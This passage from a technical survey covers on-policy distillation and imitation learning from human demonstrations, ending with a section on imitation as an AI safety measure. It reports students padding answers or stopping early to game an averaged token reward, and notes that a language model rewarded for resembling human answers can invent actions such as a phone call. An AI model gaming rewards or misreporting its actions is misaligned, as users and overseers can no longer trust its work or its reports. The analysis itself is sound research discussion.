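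The opposite problem arises when the student becomes very similar to the expert. According to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), an ordinary classifier then does no better than chance, which makes the reward noisy and training unstable. The paper's critic instead compares the student's answer with the expert's answer to the same question and can label the two a tie. Allowing ties was crucial to the method's performance.

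### Choosing a teacher, prompts, a length limit and a warm start

A sensible first choice of teacher is a version of the student's own base model that has learned something new through reinforcement learning. For any other teacher, a few hundred of the student's answers are enough to roughly check token overlap and whether correct answers get higher rewards than wrong ones. Having the teacher finish some of the student's partial answers also helps, because a teacher that can't reach a correct answer from them is unlikely to give useful token rewards there. The same stored answers can be used to compare several teachers.

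Prompts should resemble those the teacher trained on. Li and colleagues got better results from the same mathematics problems when they used the teacher's prompt format. Using the teacher's own training problems also helped, but it made the student's answers much less varied, so they suggest mixing in other problems. Wang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, many different prompts with one answer each worked better than fewer prompts with several answers. Yang and colleagues' results are a reason not to train only on problems the student fails.

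Li and colleagues got the best results with R1-Distill-1.5B at length limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. Limits of 500 and 1,000 gave the student too little to learn from, and limits of 10,000 and 15,000 led to instability late in training. These results come from one small student on mathematics, so other models need their own trial runs.

Answer length also needs monitoring because many programs average the reward over tokens. A wrong answer with a total reward of −30 over 100 tokens averages −0.3. If the student adds 900 filler tokens with a reward of zero, the average rises to −0.03. Wang and colleagues saw some students pad their answers this way and others stop after a safe opening sentence. Clipping extreme token rewards made answers shorter and raised the average score with the 4B GRPO teacher from 26.7 to 28.1. With the 1.7B GRPO teacher, replacing each reward r with log(1 + |r|)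 and keeping its original sign worked better, raising the average score from 28.1 to 30.4. This method shrinks large values but keeps their order.

Whether to use a warm start depends on the student. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 answers from Qwen3-4B before on-policy distillation. This student overlapped much more with its teacher at the start of distillation and stayed ahead of a student that had skipped the warm start. But the second student never saw those answers, so some of the advantage may have come directly from the extra data.

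Zhao and colleagues got different results with students that already had instruction training. Supervised training on the teacher's answers raised token overlap by less than one point, and distillation on stored answers worked better without that training. For pairs with low overlap, on-policy distillation reached about the same accuracy with or without a warm start. A base model therefore probably needs a warm start, while an instruction-trained student with low overlap can begin with its own stored answers. For a pair with high overlap, switching from stored to fresh answers later in training improved results further.

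Any comparison should include supervised fine-tuning alone. When Xie and colleagues tuned its learning rate separately and kept only the teacher's correct answers, supervised fine-tuning matched on-policy distillation for teachers and students that started from the same model. In their two main settings with an 8-billion-parameter student, on-policy distillation took 15 and 23 times as many GPU-hours of training as supervised fine-tuning. They also repeated four published comparisons, and on-policy distillation's lead over supervised fine-tuning shrank in all four.

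## When the demonstrator is a person

A teacher model can give a probability for every possible word or movement, but a person can't, so a learner that imitates people has to work from recordings again. Simulated-robot benchmarks mostly use recordings of another program with the same body, sensors and possible actions as the learner, so the learner could in principle reproduce every demonstration. When the recordings are of a person, the learner often can't reproduce them all, however long it trains.

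### Human and machine-made demonstrations

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 learners to compare design choices for methods that use a discriminator. For two tasks, in which a simulated hand opens a door or hammers a nail, they had both human and machine-made demonstrations, and the best choices depended on which kind they used. With machine-made demonstrations, the log density ratio was the best reward, and giving the discriminator actions as well as states usually helped. With human demonstrations, GAIL's −log(1 − D) was the best reward, and the discriminator worked better with states alone. It also needed a smaller network, a lower learning rate and more regularisation, probably because it could easily overfit to the quirks of human behaviour.

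The result for the reward is surprising, because the log ratio keeps its slope far from the demonstrations and GAIL's reward doesn't. But the learner always had to continue for 200 steps, while the people who recorded these demonstrations could stop when they thought the task was finished, and some of their recordings ran longer than 200 steps. The learner may therefore have been unable to match the demonstrators' states exactly. In that case, the reverse KL divergence behind the log ratio is infinite, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence behind GAIL's reward has an upper limit. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit helps when some mismatch is unavoidable, though two tasks are too few to confirm this.

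Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, found a similar reversal on a task that involved moving a drinks can into a bin. When trained on recordings from a reinforcement-learning program at various stages of its training, an offline reinforcement-learning method called BCQ succeeded 75 per cent of the time and behaviour cloning 65 per cent. When trained on recordings from six people of varying skill, BCQ succeeded 63 per cent of the time and cloning 86 per cent. They had no machine-made recordings to compare for the harder tasks, because the program couldn't solve them even after much tuning.

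When a program can solve the task, its demonstrations may be much easier to learn from than a person's. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024, *RLDG*) fine-tuned a robot model separately on equal numbers of successful episodes from people and from reinforcement-learning programs. The model needed 45 episodes from programs, or 300 from people, to plug in one type of connector every time. On a type of connector absent from training, 150 episodes from programs were enough for a perfect score, while 900 from people gave 90 per cent.

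To find out why, Xu and colleagues kept the states from human recordings of a similar insertion task and replaced the actions with the program's. This closed most of the gap, so the difference came mainly from the actions the demonstrators took in each state. The program moved decisively towards the hole, whereas the people's movements were mostly small and only slightly biased in the right direction. But the program had learned from a reward for success, which not every task has. It had also learned to work fast, releasing objects as soon as they cleared the edge of a bowl, and the model that copied it sometimes let go too early.

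Other kinds of machine-made data can be worse than human data. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) generates demonstrations by computer rendering. Its model for putting a mug on a coffee maker succeeded 73 per cent of the time after 150 human demonstrations, 33 per cent after 150 generated ones and 80 per cent after 1,000 generated ones.

### Few and uneven demonstrations

People work slowly, so human demonstrations are usually scarce. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a cheap robot arm to pick up a green ball and ignore two red ones. A policy called ACT, trained from scratch, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations, 18 of 40 with 50, and 37 of 40 with 100. Recording 100 demonstrations at 17 seconds each takes less than half an hour, but this was a single short task on one table.

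People also differ in skill. The table shows success rates from Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments on putting a square nut on a rod. The plain clone uses only the current observation, while the clone with memory also uses recent ones.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Plain clone | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inexperienced operators | 100 | 22% | 39% |
| Two experienced operators | 100 | 59% | 66% |
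| All four | 200 | 47% | 73% |

Adding the weaker demonstrations made the plain clone worse but improved the clone with memory, so whether to discard weaker demonstrations depends on the learner.

Weaker demonstrations may be especially useful to a learner that starts far from the good ones. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that an untrained learner's behaviour may be closer to a poor demonstration than to a good one. Their method keeps selecting the demonstrations that best match the learner's current behaviour, so a collection of mixed quality works as a curriculum without quality labels.

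### Pauses and alternative actions

A person may do different things in the same situation, such as pass an obstacle on the left or the right. A clone that predicts the average action would steer into the obstacle. Orsini and colleagues describe another problem, in which the demonstrator stops to think, so the most common action in that state is to do nothing and the useful action is rare.

In Cowling's robot recordings, the operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving, which at 30 frames per second gives about 84 nearly identical frames whose correct action is to stay still. Diffusion Policy, one of the four types of policy tested, failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the waiting time from the recordings, Diffusion Policy failed to start in 15 of 150. ACT always started, even though it had trained on the uncut recordings, so the failure depends on the policy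 as well as the data.

These policies were trained by behavioral cloning, but a reward based on demonstrations could have the same fault. Standing still in the starting pose is well inside the support of the uncut recordings, so a support-based reward would stay near its maximum for as long as the learner did nothing. PWIL's transport reward should be less prone to this because it limits how often each demonstrated pair can count.

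Memory can help the learner choose between alternatives, because what a person does next often depends on what they have just done. In another of Mandlekar and colleagues' tasks, two robot arms had to move a hammer from one container to another. The plain clone succeeded 17 per cent of the time, and the clone with memory succeeded 71 per cent of the time.

### Information the learner lacks

Xu and colleagues list viewpoint, memory and knowledge of the task as possible mismatches between a person and a robot. A person who controls a robot by hand may look around it, while the robot sees only what its wrist camera shows.

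In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the person's extra information isn't a serious obstacle, because the learner can predict the person's action from the readings it has. But acting on that prediction may work badly even if the prediction is accurate. Suppose a tool is equally likely to be in either of two drawers, and the person can see which one and always opens it. The learner can't see the tool, so its best prediction is that the person is equally likely to open either drawer. If it picks a drawer at random to match that prediction, it fails half the time.

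The robot could always succeed by trying the second drawer when the first is empty. But the person never opens an empty drawer, so that situation is outside the support of the demonstrations, and a support-based reward would be low there whatever the robot did next. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. The person would have to record new ones while seeing only through the robot's camera, and would then demonstrate how to search.

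### A different body or interface

People can demonstrate a task with their own hands, with a hand-held gripper, or by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). Teleoperation produces only movements the robot can make, but they are often clumsy. *ROVE* (2026) attributes flaws in its recordings of a humanoid robot partly to the control interface and partly to differences between operators.

*FOMI* (2026), *TouchBridge* (2026) and *Phantom* (2025) each compared the same number of demonstrations with and without the robot.

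| Paper | Demonstrations per task | Success without the robot | Success with teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FOMI* | 25 | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| *TouchBridge* | 60 | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| *Phantom* | 50 | 44% | 52% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Recording without the robot is faster, and with 300 human videos the success rate in *Phantom* rose to 84 per cent. Faster recording doesn't always make up for the mismatch, though. In *FOMI*, the 25 teleoperated demonstrations took about half an hour, long enough for a person to record about 53 without the robot, but 50 such demonstrations gave a success rate of only 59 per cent.

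Some human movements are impossible for the robot because they are too fast or out of its reach. *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites results from an earlier system, ARMADA, in which a robot could replay 1.3 per cent of recorded human motions, rising to 71.1 per cent when the demonstrators could watch a virtual robot follow their movements. This is less of a problem for imitation from motion capture when the simulated body is similar to the person's.

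### The star only the person can collect

A single behaviour that the learner can't reproduce can spoil the reward for everything else. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the person sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained on that rule may score very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score.

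An imitation reward can fail to give a learning signal even after the learner has become good at the game. Suppose the classifier tells the person's games from the learner's by the score and by a star that only the person can collect, and retrains as the learner improves. Once the learner scores as well as the person, the score no longer helps to tell them apart and may lose its weight, leaving only the star. If the classifier gives no credit for near misses, all the learner's games then earn the same reward. If it does give credit for getting close, the learner spends its time trying to reach a star it can't collect.

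An ideal classifier would still rank games without a star, because the person plays some of those too. If the person always collected the star, even an ideal classifier would give D = 0 to all of the learner's games. A reward for each step limits this problem to the moment when the person takes the star, unless the screen then shows a star count, which would mark every later state as human.

*Against mimicry* gives an example in which a robot does worse at a task by imitating a person more closely. The person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many measures, its best imitation is to knock the pile over every time. The reverse KL divergence is log 20, or about 3.0, if the robot always does this, and infinite if it ever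 stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does that.

### Which remedies help

Distance-based rewards, noise smoothing and shaping can give the learner a signal from further away. In the video game, they would guide it towards the star without making the star collectable. A curriculum could start the learner just after the star so that it could practise the rest of the game. In complete games, though, the missing star would still let the classifier distinguish the learner from the demonstrator.

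A warm start from cloning helps more, because cloning has a separate loss for each recorded action, so one impossible action doesn't stop the learner from copying the others. Reinforcement learning on the classifier's reward could then undo this progress, so it may be better to stop after cloning or to add a reward for the score.

We could also change what the reward compares. Removing the star from the classifier's input would solve the problem, much as removing actions helped Orsini and colleagues. If the distance measured only the blocks' final positions, slow stacking would score as almost perfect. Someone has to decide which differences don't matter, which is much harder with camera images than with a short list of features.

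DAgger also helps here because the person labels the states the learner visits and can show what to do when the star is out of reach.

### Meeting halfway

The person can also change the demonstrations. Christiano calls this "meeting halfway" and describes it in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* as a game with three players. The person always completes the task but tries to look like the learner while doing so. The learner tries to look like the person, and a classifier tries to tell them apart. In the video game, this works as follows:

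1. The classifier trains on games by the person and the learner.
2. The person finds out what it relies on, by inspecting its weights or by playing and watching its guesses.
3. The person stops collecting stars but still tries to score well.
4. The classifier retrains, and the process repeats until it can't tell the two apart or one of the players can't adapt any further.

With the blocks, the person would slow down to ten seconds, and slow stacking would then be exactly what the robot had to copy.

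The method can teach only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the person's abilities and the learner's. Training fails if the classifier can divide the ways of doing the task into two groups, one that the learner can't manage and one that the person can't. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the intersection of their abilities contains no way of moving. The trained system may therefore be much less capable than either the person or the learner.

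The process also has practical difficulties. The person has to understand the classifier, which is easy if it has a few weights and hard if it is a large neural network. They may also be unable to move as the learner does. Christiano suggests that an AI assistant could carry out simple instructions for them, such as moving to a given point. If the classifier trains only against the latest behaviour, the players can keep returning to earlier behaviour, so it should also train on earlier attempts. The process needs a lot of human time, at least until the learner can anticipate how the process would end.

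Having the person adjust their demonstrations toward the learner also doesn't solve the problem of a distant start. An untrained learner fails at the task and the person always completes it, so at first the classifier can tell them apart whatever the person does. The learner still needs a warm start or a curriculum before the person's adjustments can matter.

*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) tested a simpler version of the idea, without a classifier. Fifteen people demonstrated two tasks with a hand-held gripper, and a model of the robot's dynamics estimated which of their movements the robot could follow. Feedback about the movements it could not follow came through a coloured display after each demonstration, vibrations in the handle during it, or both.

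| Feedback to the demonstrator | Inserting a peg | Tracing a circle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Display | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

The figures are the robot's success rates after training. When demonstrators had feedback, training also gave no weight to movements the robot couldn't follow. Without that step, the success rate with both kinds of feedback was still 88 per cent on each task, so the improvement came almost entirely from the demonstrations. Some of it may be due to practice, because everyone worked without feedback first.

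Movements also have to be consistent. On the peg task, vibration alone produced the demonstrations that were easiest for the robot to follow, but they varied more between attempts, which probably explains the lower success rate.

### Text compared with robots

A language model usually starts much closer to its human demonstrators. Pretraining already teaches it to predict human writing, and it writes with the same tokens as a person, so it has nothing like a joint that moves too slowly. Rewards for overlap with human reference texts can still be flat at first, as they were on NarrativeQA, but a short warm start fixed that.

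Robots have no comparable supply of data. Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026) note in *RDGen* that robot actions, unlike text, cannot be collected from the web, because a real or simulated robot has to carry out each trajectory. Pretraining on data from many robots does help. In Cowling's experiment, the pretrained model π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations, compared with 1 of 40 for ACT, but it had no measurable advantage after 100 demonstrations. When fine-tuning changed less than a thousandth of its weights, π0.5 succeeded in only 4 of 110 attempts across all amounts of data.

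A model's text can overlap with a person's even when the model can't do what the text describes. For example, a person who answers a customer may first have phoned a supplier. A model without a phone can't do that, but it can easily write that it did, so a reward for resembling human answers can teach it to invent the call.

### Human imitation as a safety measure

Imitating people is attractive for AI safety because a perfect imitator would do only what a person would do. *Against mimicry* accepts that perfect imitation would rule out most catastrophes, but argues that imitation offers no guarantee for a system that can't match people exactly. Such a system's behavior depends on how it approximates the people it imitates.

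A reward that is flat outside human behaviour does not help with that approximation. Suppose the block-stacking robot can either stack slowly or throw a block across the room. The person does neither, so an ideal discriminator gives both the same reward, and a trained one may score them differently for arbitrary reasons. The learner therefore has no reliable incentive to prefer slow stacking, which is the harmless error.

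*Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests that a classifier that can recognise catastrophic actions would treat them as a sign of the AI, which would give the learner a reason to avoid them. This works only if the classifier is less certain about the learner's other actions. If it already identifies all of them as the AI's, a catastrophic action does not lower the learner's reward any further. *Imitation and justification* proposes that the person and the learner explain their actions, so that an evaluator can give low scores to complex actions that serve no purpose a person would claim. These scores could rank errors outside human behaviour if the evaluator can spot false explanations.

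One reply is that a supervised learner doesn't need an imitation reward. Cloning trains directly on what people did, so it has a gradient from the start and never searches for behaviour that scores well with a flawed classifier. It is also common. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, points out that translation systems copy human translators and image-recognition systems copy human labellers.

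Supervised training provides the missing signal, but it doesn't rank errors by how harmful they are either. Suppose a model behaves like a person 95 per cent of the time and does something no person would do the other 5 per cent. Its average loss is higher than a perfect imitator's by −log 0.95, or about 0.05, whether that 5 per cent is harmless or dangerous. More training can reduce the 5 per cent, and nothing in the loss favours dangerous behaviour, which is an advantage over maximising an unreliable reward.

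*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model that imitates human decisions may learn an approximation of human planning, and that an imperfect copy of a planner might plan for the wrong goals. The post doesn't test this with an experiment.

The reply is strongest for text, where a model can reproduce any human answer token by token. But cloning would teach the block-stacking robot to attempt a three-second stack, which it can't complete, and would teach it little about what to do after a miss.
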